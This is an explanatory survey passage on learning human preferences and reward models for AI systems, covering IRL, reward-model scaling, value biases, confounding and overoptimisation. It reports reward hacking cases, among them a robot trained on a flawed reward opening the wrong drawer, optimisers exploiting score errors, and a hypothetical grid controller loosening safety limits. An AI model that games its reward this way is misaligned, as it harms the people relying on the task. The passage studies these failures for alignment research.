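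The recovered reward also explains what people write, which is different from representing what they want. Suppose a company gives refunds to loyal customers, so a woman whose kettle has broken tells it that she has been a customer for 20 years. She wants the refund, but it isn't part of the environment because it arrives after the text ends. The method therefore has to attach the refund's value to the words about loyalty, just as the shaped reward attached 10 points to the step towards X. If the company starts to decide refunds by serial number, those words will get her nothing, but their recovered reward will still be high.

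Many writers are also poor examples to learn from. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists near-optimal demonstrations among the assumptions behind inverse reinforcement learning. But the text that language models learn from includes insults by internet trolls, and a model can assign a popular misconception a higher probability than the correction. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained on its own recovered reward could amplify its biases, rewarding itself for false or harmful statements that match patterns it has learned.

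A better argument for learning from varied text is that it describes people acting in different circumstances. A blogger might explain that she avoided the motorway until her employer introduced flexible hours. To predict many such posts, a language model has to learn a lot about why people do things, and it can often answer questions about what the blogger cared about sensibly. The content could thus supply the variation that the dynamics of writing lack. But this knowledge is separate from the recovered reward, which only ranks ways of continuing a text. Someone who uses the model's judgement instead of that reward is relying on what people have written about each other's motives, including their normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

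The instructions also change which preferences the method recovers. Li and colleagues used questions whose preferred answers differed by field, and told the model which field to judge for. With instructions for academic work, the model chose the preferred answer in 77 per cent of the academic comparisons. With instructions for entertainment, it chose the preferred answer in 72 per cent of the entertainment comparisons but only 30 per cent of the academic ones. This is useful for serving different people, but it means the model contains many reward functions, and someone has to choose between them.

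### Fifteen million votes

Reward models learn from explicit comparisons instead. The usual method gives each answer a score and takes the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B to be σ(score of A − score of B), the same formula as for the choice between £10 and £15. Raters are expensive, so Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used votes from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They built about 15 million pairs of answers to the same question, treated the answer with more net votes as preferred, and trained models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters.

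A preliminary test with 800,000 pairs from each source gave early signs that preferences carry over between subjects. A model trained on StackExchange predicted 62.8 per cent of visitors' choices on a chatbot-comparison website, and one trained only on StackExchange's mathematics section predicted 62.9 per cent. Votes on maths answers evidently reflect something that people also want from a chatbot, perhaps clarity or correctness. Both figures are much closer to the 50 per cent expected from guessing than to 100 per cent.

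The effect of more data depended on the kind of test:

- In the *adversarial* tests, one answer was well written but contained a planted error, missed part of the question or went off the topic. Models of all three sizes improved steadily with more data, following a power law.
- In the *objective* tests, such as maths and coding, one answer was provably right. The largest model improved on all six, and the smallest on none. The middle one improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones.
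- In the *subjective* tests, people or an AI system had chosen the answer they liked better. More data didn't help a model of any size, and some results got worse.

Wang and colleagues attribute the flat subjective results mainly to style. Early in training, the models relied heavily on length. They were right 82 per cent of the time when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57 per cent when voters had preferred the shorter one. With more data, they improved on the second group without getting worse on the first, so they relied less on length. Some of the subjective tests reward length, however, so as the models learned to favour concise answers, they increasingly disagreed with the raters for those tests.

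The evidence supports part of this explanation. When the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model beat the middle one on most of the subjective tests. But more training data didn't help even then, which they call an open question. Style also can't be the whole reason, because the ratings by trained experts were flat too, and the adjustment made little difference to them.

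Another possibility is that the raters want different things from each other and from StackExchange's voters. A model trained on pooled ratings learns one ranking for all raters, and it can't learn what one community likes from 15 million votes cast by another. The objective tests avoid this problem because everyone should agree on the right answer to a sum, but they measure whether a model can recognise a correct answer more than whether it understands what people value.

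Training on the votes first still helped models learn from raters. After further training on about 7,000 expert comparisons, the largest model scored 77.2 per cent on a maths test if it had first learned from the votes and 69.9 per cent if it hadn't. The difference was smaller for predicting chatbot users' choices, at 66.7 against 64.8 per cent.

### A power law for telling writers apart

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, report a power law for POLAR, a method that uses no human preferences in its main stage of training. They collected answers from many language models and trained a network to recognise which two of three answers came from the same model. In a second stage, they trained it on answers that people had ranked. The network needs a reference answer, and it gives higher scores to answers that resemble that reference.

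The power law describes the first stage. For five networks with between 50 million and 1 billion parameters, the error on new examples followed

L = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425)

where *N* is the number of parameters. Making the network ten times as large therefore reduces the error by about 9 per cent. The fit is very close, but *L* measures how well the network tells language models apart. It is a law about recognising behaviour, and a network could become perfect at this without any information about which behaviour people prefer.

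On tests of human preference, POLAR did much better than earlier reward models, ranking 81.0 per cent of science and engineering answers correctly, against 54.8 per cent for the best competitor. But the gain from size mostly disappeared, with the 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameter versions getting similar results. Versions that had skipped the first stage did nearly as well. Size and the first stage mattered more when Dou and colleagues used the scores to train other language models. Llama 3.1's average on 20 tests rose from 47.4 to 52.7 per cent with the smaller version and to 56.3 per cent with the larger. Ranking fixed pairs is a different job from guiding a system that searches for high scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies the second job by treating one large reward model as the truth.

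Dou and colleagues leave preferences out of the first stage because, they argue, a standard of quality often has an opposite that reverses the ranking, so no list of standards could be complete. Their reasoning recalls Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. POLAR avoids choosing a standard until somebody provides a reference answer. This is a sensible design for a grader, but the information about what people want then comes from the reference answer, and nobody could provide one for a plan that no human could have written.

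### Values or style?

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests which kind of explanation language models favour when more than one fits a person's choices. In its introductory example, a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain her options, even if she has to wait longer for an appointment. These doctors all happen to specialise in family medicine, so her assistant could conclude either that she values understanding her treatment or that she likes family doctors.

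They first showed a model 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user. Every choice paired a deeper value with a superficial feature. For instance, the user might always choose an AI system that avoids harm and speaks formally over one that is just and speaks informally. The researchers then swapped the features and asked the model which system the user would choose next, one that avoids harm but speaks informally or one that is just but speaks formally. The first answer matches the user's earlier choices on value, and the second matches them on style.

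Across nine models and about 105,000 trials, the models followed the value 30 per cent of the time. Every model did so less than half the time, and larger models did so slightly less often than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the rate to 25 per cent.

The user's choices fit both explanations perfectly, so there is no correct answer, and the 70 per cent are not errors. More choices of the same kind can't separate the two explanations, so a model that starts by giving the value a 30 per cent probability should still do so after 40 choices. The results are consistent with this, at 31 per cent with the fewest examples and 30 per cent with the most. The experiment therefore measures the model's default interpretation when the data fit both explanations.

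An accuracy test would need examples where the explanations predict different choices. Suppose the user follows whichever consideration matters to her 90 per cent of the time. If she picks the harmless informal system once, the odds in favour of the value should rise ninefold, so a model that gave it a 30 per cent probability should now give it about 79 per cent. StackExchange's votes contained many examples of this kind, because voters often preferred the shorter answer. The WorldPM models learned from these votes to rely less on length.

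Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the value isn't always reasonable and that perfect confounding is a worst case. In one version, which comes closer to testing ability, they told the models to go by the underlying value, and the rate rose only to 33 per cent. The models did well when the researchers also told them which value each option represented, so they seem to have had trouble working out which value explained the choices. In the validation studies, people matched the options to their descriptions 98 per cent of the time, but they could see the descriptions, so this doesn't show what a person would guess from the choices alone.

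The nine models were versions of Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, all from April 2025 or earlier. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable and may have different defaults or follow the instruction better. But even a more capable model couldn't learn from the confounded examples which explanation is true.

### When preferences and prompts go together

Real preference data are rarely confounded so completely, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) show in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that partial confounding can do considerable damage. They treat a pair of answers like a drug in a medical trial, and aim to predict what a person would choose if given a different pair. The recorded choices are enough to predict this only under certain conditions. For example, the people who see one kind of answer must not differ systematically from those who see another, and the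 features that matter must appear in every combination.

Ordinary data collection often breaks both conditions because people write their own prompts. For example, a doctor might ask a chatbot technical questions, get answers full of jargon, and like them. A system trained on her ratings could then predict that everyone who asks a medical question wants jargon.

In their first experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They varied how strongly the two were correlated in the training data, and tested each reward model on new answers with the same correlation as its training data and on answers where the correlation was negative.

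| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on similar data (the middle column) barely changes, so testing only on such data would reveal almost nothing wrong. When truthful answers nearly always follow the instructions too, a model that gives the two features the wrong weights still ranks most pairs correctly. The error matters when the model has to choose between a truthful answer that ignores the instructions and a false one that follows them. In the popular dataset used in the paper, the two features naturally have a correlation of 0.63.

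Their second experiment used a dataset in which one set of raters judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and another judged harmlessness on requests designed to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers trained models to predict both kinds of judgement, then tested them on predicting how each set of raters would judge the other's prompts. Accuracy was below 55 per cent, even though the models were given the standard to apply. It improved when the training data included some prompts judged by the other standard, and improved further with a network designed to prevent the model from using the type of prompt as a proxy for the rater's standard.

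Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that researchers should deliberately vary the features of answers rather than rely on whatever ratings users happen to provide. The maze experiments led to similar advice, since choosing informative environments worked better than observing more behavior in the same one. The two also note that data from several environments may identify preferences under weaker conditions, but they leave the details to future work. Even under ideal conditions, their method identifies only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt. Adding the same number to the scores of all answers to one prompt leaves these differences unchanged, so reward models have the same gap as Li and colleagues' method.

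### Love or freedom

If preference data leave some questions open, a reward model's answers to them must depend on something other than those data. Most reward models start as pretrained language models, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that they keep some of the values they start with. The researchers asked ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave to every word in the vocabulary. One developer had trained two of the reward models on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "Love", and the Llama version to forms of "Freedom".

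This was part of a wider pattern. Psychologists distinguish *agency*, which concerns individual goals such as success and freedom, from *communion*, which concerns relationships such as family and friendship. Across 27 questions about something good, such as the greatest thing ever, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did. Across 27 questions about something bad, such as the worst thing ever, both differences reversed. The differences were medium-sized. Both kinds of reward model ranked communion words highly, with an average of 5 in the top 10 for Gemma and 3.67 for Llama, but only the Llama models also had agency words in the top 10.

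Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities of the original language models, before any preference training. They trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training and then levelled off. With about 100,000 comparisons or more, most of it disappeared. But a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons, and two models trained by other researchers with a different method still showed a large gap after more than 630,000.

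In Bayesian terms, pretraining supplies the prior, P(R), which should matter less as evidence accumulates. Its influence did shrink somewhat with more preference data, so more data do help. The influence lasts longest on questions that the comparisons have little to do with. For example, people rating chatbot answers rarely have to choose between love and freedom. Ambitious value learning needs answers to many questions that ordinary preference data hardly cover.

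The result also casts some doubt on the idea that enough human text leads to one general model of human preferences. Google and Meta both trained on enormous amounts of text, yet their models answer this question differently. Christian and colleagues compared the original models' probabilities for "Love" and "Freedom" in 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models. The gap appeared in every pairing and generally grew with model size. One-word answers are a crude measure, and a model might weigh love and freedom more sensibly in a real decision. But people also disagree about this question, so neither answer is an error that more text would obviously correct.

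### A shared map with different weights

More recent work suggests that different language models represent the relationships between values in similar ways. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's description of how its AI models should behave. They studied four open models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each value, they compared a model's internal activity when it gave answers supporting the value with its activity when it gave answers opposing it. They then measured how similar the resulting patterns were for every pair of values.

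The pattern of similarities between values was largely the same across models, with an average correlation of 0.84. Liu and colleagues call this initial evidence that different models share one space of values. A shared space is compatible with the disagreement between Llama and Gemma, because two language models could have similar concepts of freedom and love but rank them differently, like the two drivers who differed only in how much they valued speed and comfort. However, the models learned from overlapping text, and the study didn't compare the pattern with how people's own values relate to each other.

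Liu and colleagues also trained the models on one value at a time, using 49 of the 66, and measured how their choices changed in invented situations where two values conflicted. Training on one value shifted many of the others. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted the size of the shift, with a correlation of only 0.05, compared with 0.45 for the best measure based on the models' internal activity. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that training a model to be more empathetic can make it more likely to promote conspiracy theories. A developer who teaches a model one value in one kind of situation therefore also changes how it acts on other values, and even the best measure predicts those changes only moderately well.

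## What happens when a machine optimises the inferred utility in new situations?

Suppose a self-driving car takes over the commuter's drive and maximises one of the rewards that fitted her choices, the one that gives 6 points for passing the trees along the back roads. A new link road has created a five-minute loop past the trees. Each lap loses 5 points for time and gains 6 for the trees, so the car keeps going round.

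This would be a mistake even if she does love the trees. She used to pass them once on each drive, so her choices didn't show how much she would value a second lap, let alone a fortieth, and the model filled that gap by adding six points every time.

A machine that maximises an inferred utility function tends to choose whatever the function overrates, including states that nobody has ever reached. If it only predicted behaviour, an error would matter only as often as the affected situation came up. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem in statistical terms. A reward model learns from one distribution of outputs, but optimising its score produces a different distribution, which may include outputs that were rare or absent in the data, so a model that predicts well on the first may still lead to bad results on the second.

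### Picking the best of N options

Suppose a machine chooses among N plans whose true values follow a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The machine sees only a score for each plan, which is the true value plus a random error of the same typical size. The score ranks 75 per cent of pairs correctly, which is about as accurate as the reward models in the previous section.

Now suppose that a flaw in the score gives one plan in 1,000 a score of 10 although its true value is −5. Predictive accuracy on random pairs falls only from 75 to about 74.9 per cent. The table shows what happens when the machine picks the plan with the highest score.

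| Plans to choose from | Average score, no flaw | Average true value, no flaw | Chance of picking a flawed plan | Average true value, with flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 63% | −2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | almost 100% | −5.0 |

Random error makes the machine overestimate its chosen plan, which on average is worth only half its score, but searching through more plans still helps. With the flaw, more search helps a little at first and then does a great deal of harm.

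Real systems don't have to follow this pattern. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways the true reward can change as selection gets stronger: it can keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

### The wrong drawer

A robot experiment shows how the usual checks can miss such a flaw. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, the reward model that learned from over a million robot recordings. The arm's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it failed and opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. When they trained it on the simulator's own record of success, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the rate of opening the upper drawer hardly changed.

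Robometer had looked accurate beforehand. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time. In most failures, however, the robot achieved very little, and these are easy to recognise. When the robot had opened the wrong drawer, the success scored higher only 54 per cent of the time. Such attempts made up about a sixth of the failures, so they had little effect on the overall figure.

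Luo and colleagues explain the result with the same exponential rule as the Boltzmann model. Training that keeps a policy close to its starting point changes the frequency of each outcome in proportion to the exponential of its score divided by a temperature. Suppose the robot starts with 17 per cent successes, 14 per cent wrong drawers and 69 per cent other failures, which score 0.6, 0.55 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.4, training changes the mix to about 35, 25 and 40 per cent. The wrong drawer becomes more common, despite scoring lower than success, because it scores much higher than the failures it replaces.

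The problem carried over when they ran the trained policies on a real robot arm, with 120 attempts for each row of this table:

| Source of reward in training | Right drawer | Wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of success | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The last row shows their fix. They edited the images to put every object the instruction didn't name back in its original place, then rescored the attempt with Robometer. Robometer no longer scored opening the upper drawer as progress.

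The researchers can also use their rule to predict failures before training starts. In a cube-stacking task, they predicted which of three layouts would cause trouble. Training raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20 to 69 per cent in that layout, but not in the other two. However, the researchers had to know which kind of failure to look for, and the repair assumes that the instruction names everything that should move. Both conditions are reasonable for a drawer, but it would be much harder to list everything that should stay the same while a machine reorganises a city.

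### How much more data helps

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this rise and fall in language models. Human ratings were too expensive, so they let a large reward model play the part of the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, on which they trained smaller reward models. They then used the smaller models to pick the best of *n* answers and checked the choices against the large one. The true gain followed the formula

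gain = d(α − βd)

where *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the original mix, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks when *d* reaches α/(2β) and disappears when it reaches α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues think random error explains why the true gain was smaller than the score suggested, but not why it eventually fell. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops being useful. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem, although Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data.

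*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies one. Its researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the truth and trained models with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They enlarged the dataset by adding new prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. They then gave each trained model up to 8,192 candidate answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest true gain it reached at any level of selection. With *M* comparisons, this peak closely followed

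peak gain = a + b√(log M)

The growth is probably so slow because the best of *N* draws from a bell curve improves only with the square root of the logarithm of *N*. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and even perfect labels can only identify the best of those. The true values without the flaw rise slowly in the earlier table for the same reason.

If the constant *a* is zero, squaring the number of comparisons multiplies the peak by √2, an increase of about 41 per cent. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, which is nearly a squaring, would raise the peak by 40 per cent. Raising it by another 41 per cent would take 90 billion comparisons. Doubling the 300,000 would add less than 3 per cent. The fitted curves include a constant, so the actual percentages will differ somewhat.

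The exact formula is also uncertain. For the smallest model, a curve based on log *M* fitted almost as well as one based on the square root of log *M*, explaining 99.0 per cent of the variation compared with 99.2. Under the log *M* curve, squaring the dataset would double the gain. Curves based on *M* or its square root fitted much worse, explaining 57 and 80 per cent. Under either of the two better curves, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the dataset.

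More data also make it safe to search more candidates, but the theory implies that their number can grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Beyond that, extra search can't use any more information about what is good and may start to exploit errors.

These results are encouraging for a machine that chooses among ordinary answers, because more comparisons kept raising the peak. But the "truth" was another reward model, so the experiments measure how well one model learns to score highly on another. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what they want, and cite Armstrong and Mindermann on that problem. The newer study also drew its test prompts from the same source as its training prompts, so it didn't test new kinds of situations.

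*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a language model on scores from a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain, and then tested it on medical questions from outside the training set. True performance peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the score the model was trained to maximise climbed to 72 per cent.

### Staying close to the familiar

If unfamiliar answers cause the damage, a machine could avoid them. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When the second network predicts badly, the answer is probably unlike those it was trained on, so they subtracted a penalty from the answer's score. They tested this on school maths problems and varied reasoning puzzles, although the second network had been trained only on the maths. The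 table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| How the machine picks an answer | Maths, at best | Maths, from 512 answers | Puzzles, at best | Puzzles, from 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Most familiar | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Both combined | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

The penalty largely prevented the fall in maths. On the puzzles, where the reward model was least reliable, the machine did best when it picked the most familiar answer without using the reward model.

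That works when the typical answer is a good one, but the plans ambitious value learning is meant to find will often look unfamiliar. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a selection rule that provably prevents this kind of exploitation but may be too conservative in practice.

Developers can also limit how far training moves a model from its original behaviour. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, penalising this movement had much the same effect as stopping training early, and it didn't let the model reach a higher true reward for the same amount of movement.

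### How much information a safe reward needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) asks how accurate a fixed reward must be before a very capable machine can safely maximise it. In the paper's model, the machine predicts exactly what its actions will lead to and chooses between plans only by their outcomes. The paper compares this machine with one that acts at random. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless, because doing serious damage takes skill.

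They prove a lower limit on the information that the reward must contain about what people want. In a simplified version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe:

information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here *p* is the probability that a capable machine could bring about a given outcome if it tried. *D* measures how much more often the machine must reach a safe outcome than it would by maximising an arbitrary reward. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, the machine must reach a safe one at least half the time, and *p* is one in a billion. *D* is then about 4 bits, and the reward needs at least 4 billion bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so this would take about 13,000 times as many comparisons as the largest dataset in the scaling study.

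The number is so large because knowing one safe outcome isn't enough. That outcome will probably be impossible, so the reward has to rank a vast number of alternatives correctly. Developers can fix any particular failure once they know about it. For example, if a machine that runs a power grid reduces outages by loosening the safety limits that trigger shutdowns, they can penalise that. But there are too many other possible failures to list.

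The theorem assumes that knowing whether one outcome is good gives no information about any other, which isn't true of people's preferences, as de Font-Reaulx's scorpion example illustrates. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of equally good outcomes and argue that the requirement would remain enormous. That argument also assumes that reaching any member of a group is about as hard as reaching one particular member. The result is therefore better evidence that a safe reward must generalise extremely well than that no reward could generalise that well.

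They also prove that limiting optimisation can help. However little information a designer can supply, some combination of reward and optimisation strength does better than acting blindly. The proof doesn't identify the right strength, and a weaker optimiser gives up some of the benefit. They also suggest letting the machine keep learning what people want while it acts, which several designs do in some form.

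### Treating a stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) opens with an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot. She expects the robot to encounter grass and dirt, so she rewards it for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. When the robot encounters lava, which her reward doesn't mention, it drives straight through.

In *inverse reward design*, the robot treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she chose a reward which works well where she expected to use it:

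P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp( β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training )

where β expresses how good Alice is at designing rewards. The training environment had no lava, so a reward that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. The robot therefore learns that it doesn't know how Alice feels about lava. Standard IRL could learn the same from demonstrations, since it also leaves open whatever the demonstrations never tested.

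Knowing this is useful only if it changes the machine's plans. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a machine that maximises its average reward across candidate reward functions acts as if their average were the true one. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a grid with one square of unknown reward. Crossing the square has an expected value of 8.0, compared with 5.2 for going round, so the machine crosses. If it instead plans with the expected reward minus two standard deviations, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and the machine goes round.

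Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a similar rule, planning for the worst reward that was still plausible. In simple simulations, their robot reliably avoided the lava. It also avoided the lava when it had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements for each square. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the three types Alice knew about, sometimes labelling lava as the target.

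The same caution makes the robot avoid good surprises. It would drive round an unexpected pot of gold just as it drives round lava. Almost everything that ambitious value learning is supposed to achieve would be unfamiliar, so a cautious enough machine would avoid most of it.

The robot also needs a safe baseline, because "worst" depends on what it compares a plan with. If it compares every plan with staying where it is, it tends to stay put whenever it is very unsure. That can be dangerous, for example if the machine is driving on a motorway. Comparing with its usual behaviour in training worked best in these experiments, but the researchers expect the right baseline to vary.

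Inverse reward design still depends heavily on reward inference. Its list of candidate rewards must include one close to the true reward, and it needs an accurate model of the mistakes designers make.

### Corrections and irreversible mistakes

A machine could instead act on its best guess and let people correct it. The method by Amin and colleagues limits how many times the machine can be wrong, to about 1,570 for ten features, but not how much harm any one mistake can do. The first mistake could be selling someone's house.

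Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most guarantees for learning algorithms assume that every mistake is recoverable. They instead score each decision by its probability of avoiding disaster, and multiply these probabilities to get the overall chance of avoiding it. A machine with a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding disaster each day has about a 48 per cent chance of avoiding it for two years.

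They prove that a machine able to ask a mentor what to do before it acts must, in general, either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a machine could learn by ordinary means if no mistake were catastrophic, both the rate of questions and the shortfall from the mentor's performance approach zero over time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses this idea in an agent that asks for help when a situation is unlike anything it has seen and gradually becomes self-sufficient.

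This approach hardly needs reward inference, because the machine learns what the mentor would do, not why. For the same reason, the only assurance is that the machine will do nearly as well as the mentor. A mentor can warn a trainee driver about ice, but nobody has the experience to say whether a new plan for the world economy is safe. The machine also has to recognise unfamiliar situations, even when they look ordinary.

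### A helper that doesn't know the goal

In the assistance games that Russell and his colleagues proposed, the machine is uncertain what the person wants. This gives it a reason to watch the person, ask questions and accept correction, as long as what it learns might change what it does.

Suppose a car is choosing the commuter's route during the roadworks and has narrowed her motives to two. If she hates being late, the motorway is better by 3 points, and if she likes the trees, the back roads are better by 3. Asking her loses 1 point because it annoys her, but she will answer truthfully. At even odds, guessing loses 1.5 points on average, so the car should ask. Once the car is 90 per cent sure, guessing loses only 0.3 points on average, so it should choose without asking.

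That is sensible if one of the two motives is right. But suppose she avoids motorways because an accident frightened her. She stays on the back roads throughout the roadworks, and each morning the car becomes more confident that she likes trees, until it stops asking. When a tree-lined motorway opens, the car takes her that way. Her real motive was not one of the two the car considered, so the car lost the uncertainty that would have made it ask her first.

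Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small settings, with about ten possible goals at most. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled them up to a version of the building game Minecraft, in which an assistant that can't see the plan helps someone build a house. This version has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

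A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero uses one part of its network to predict the finished house and another to predict the person's next action, then plans its own actions using both predictions. In tests, it reduced the number of actions a simulated builder needed from 245 to 179 and built about a quarter of the house. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper reduced the number only to 241.

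Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with the system than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. The system also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks itself.

To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of how people build. The model that best predicted people's next actions finished only 41 per cent of a house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80 per cent. Small errors in its predictions seem to have added up. When they added planning towards the goal, the model finished 75 per cent. It predicted individual actions slightly less well, but models with planning seemed to produce the best assistants.

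These experiments are strong evidence that a machine can act well when it is very uncertain about a goal, but weaker evidence that it can find out what people value. The researchers chose the goals from a collection of houses, showed each person the plan, and calculated the reward from it. The machine's prior therefore covered the right kind of goal, and the machine practised with the true reward available, as Shah and colleagues' system did in one of their tests.

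Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a user with a written task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions and less to gain from fooling the user. But the judge would set the assistant's reward, and the assistant would get its idea of what people want from whoever wrote the list of tasks.

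### Aiming for less

All of these designs become easier if the machine doesn't need a general utility function. It could instead learn what people want in a single domain. It could still outperform humans there, since people can often judge results they couldn't produce. A passenger can tell that a ride was smooth without being able to drive that well. But the machine still needs a reward that remains reliable when optimised, even for a task as narrow as opening a drawer. It also needs to know about anything outside the domain that its actions might affect, such as the neighbours' cars when it parks.

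Another option is for the machine to follow norms, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose. A machine that checks its actions against rules has less reason to search for extreme outcomes, and Marklund and colleagues' theorems apply only to machines that judge plans by their results. However, Marklund and colleagues also note that this option gives up an advantage of rewarding outcomes, which is that a designer could reward a machine for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

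Following norms also takes some inference, unless someone writes them all down. If nobody overtakes on a village high street, the reason could be a law, courtesy to pedestrians, or that drivers there are rarely in a hurry. An ambulance driver deciding whether to overtake needs to know which reason applies. Similarly, a machine has to work out what a norm is for before it can apply it to a new case, which is a smaller version of the problem of inferring rewards.

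Learning only enough to avoid catastrophe requires less of reward inference than any of the other narrower aims, because almost any sensible reward would rule out catastrophic outcomes. The machine would need to know that someone doesn't want her city flooded or taken out of human control, but not whether she would prefer it to be like New York or like Jakarta.

Even to avoid only catastrophes, the machine must recognise them in forms that nobody has seen. Suppose a filter catches 99.9 per cent of catastrophic plans. If a machine considers a million plans, of which 10,000 would be catastrophic, about ten of those get through. If the machine picks at random from everything that passes, it will choose one of those ten about once in 100,000 times. If it picks the plan with the highest score, and the ten score highest because the score leaves out some harm they would do, it will choose one of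 them every time.
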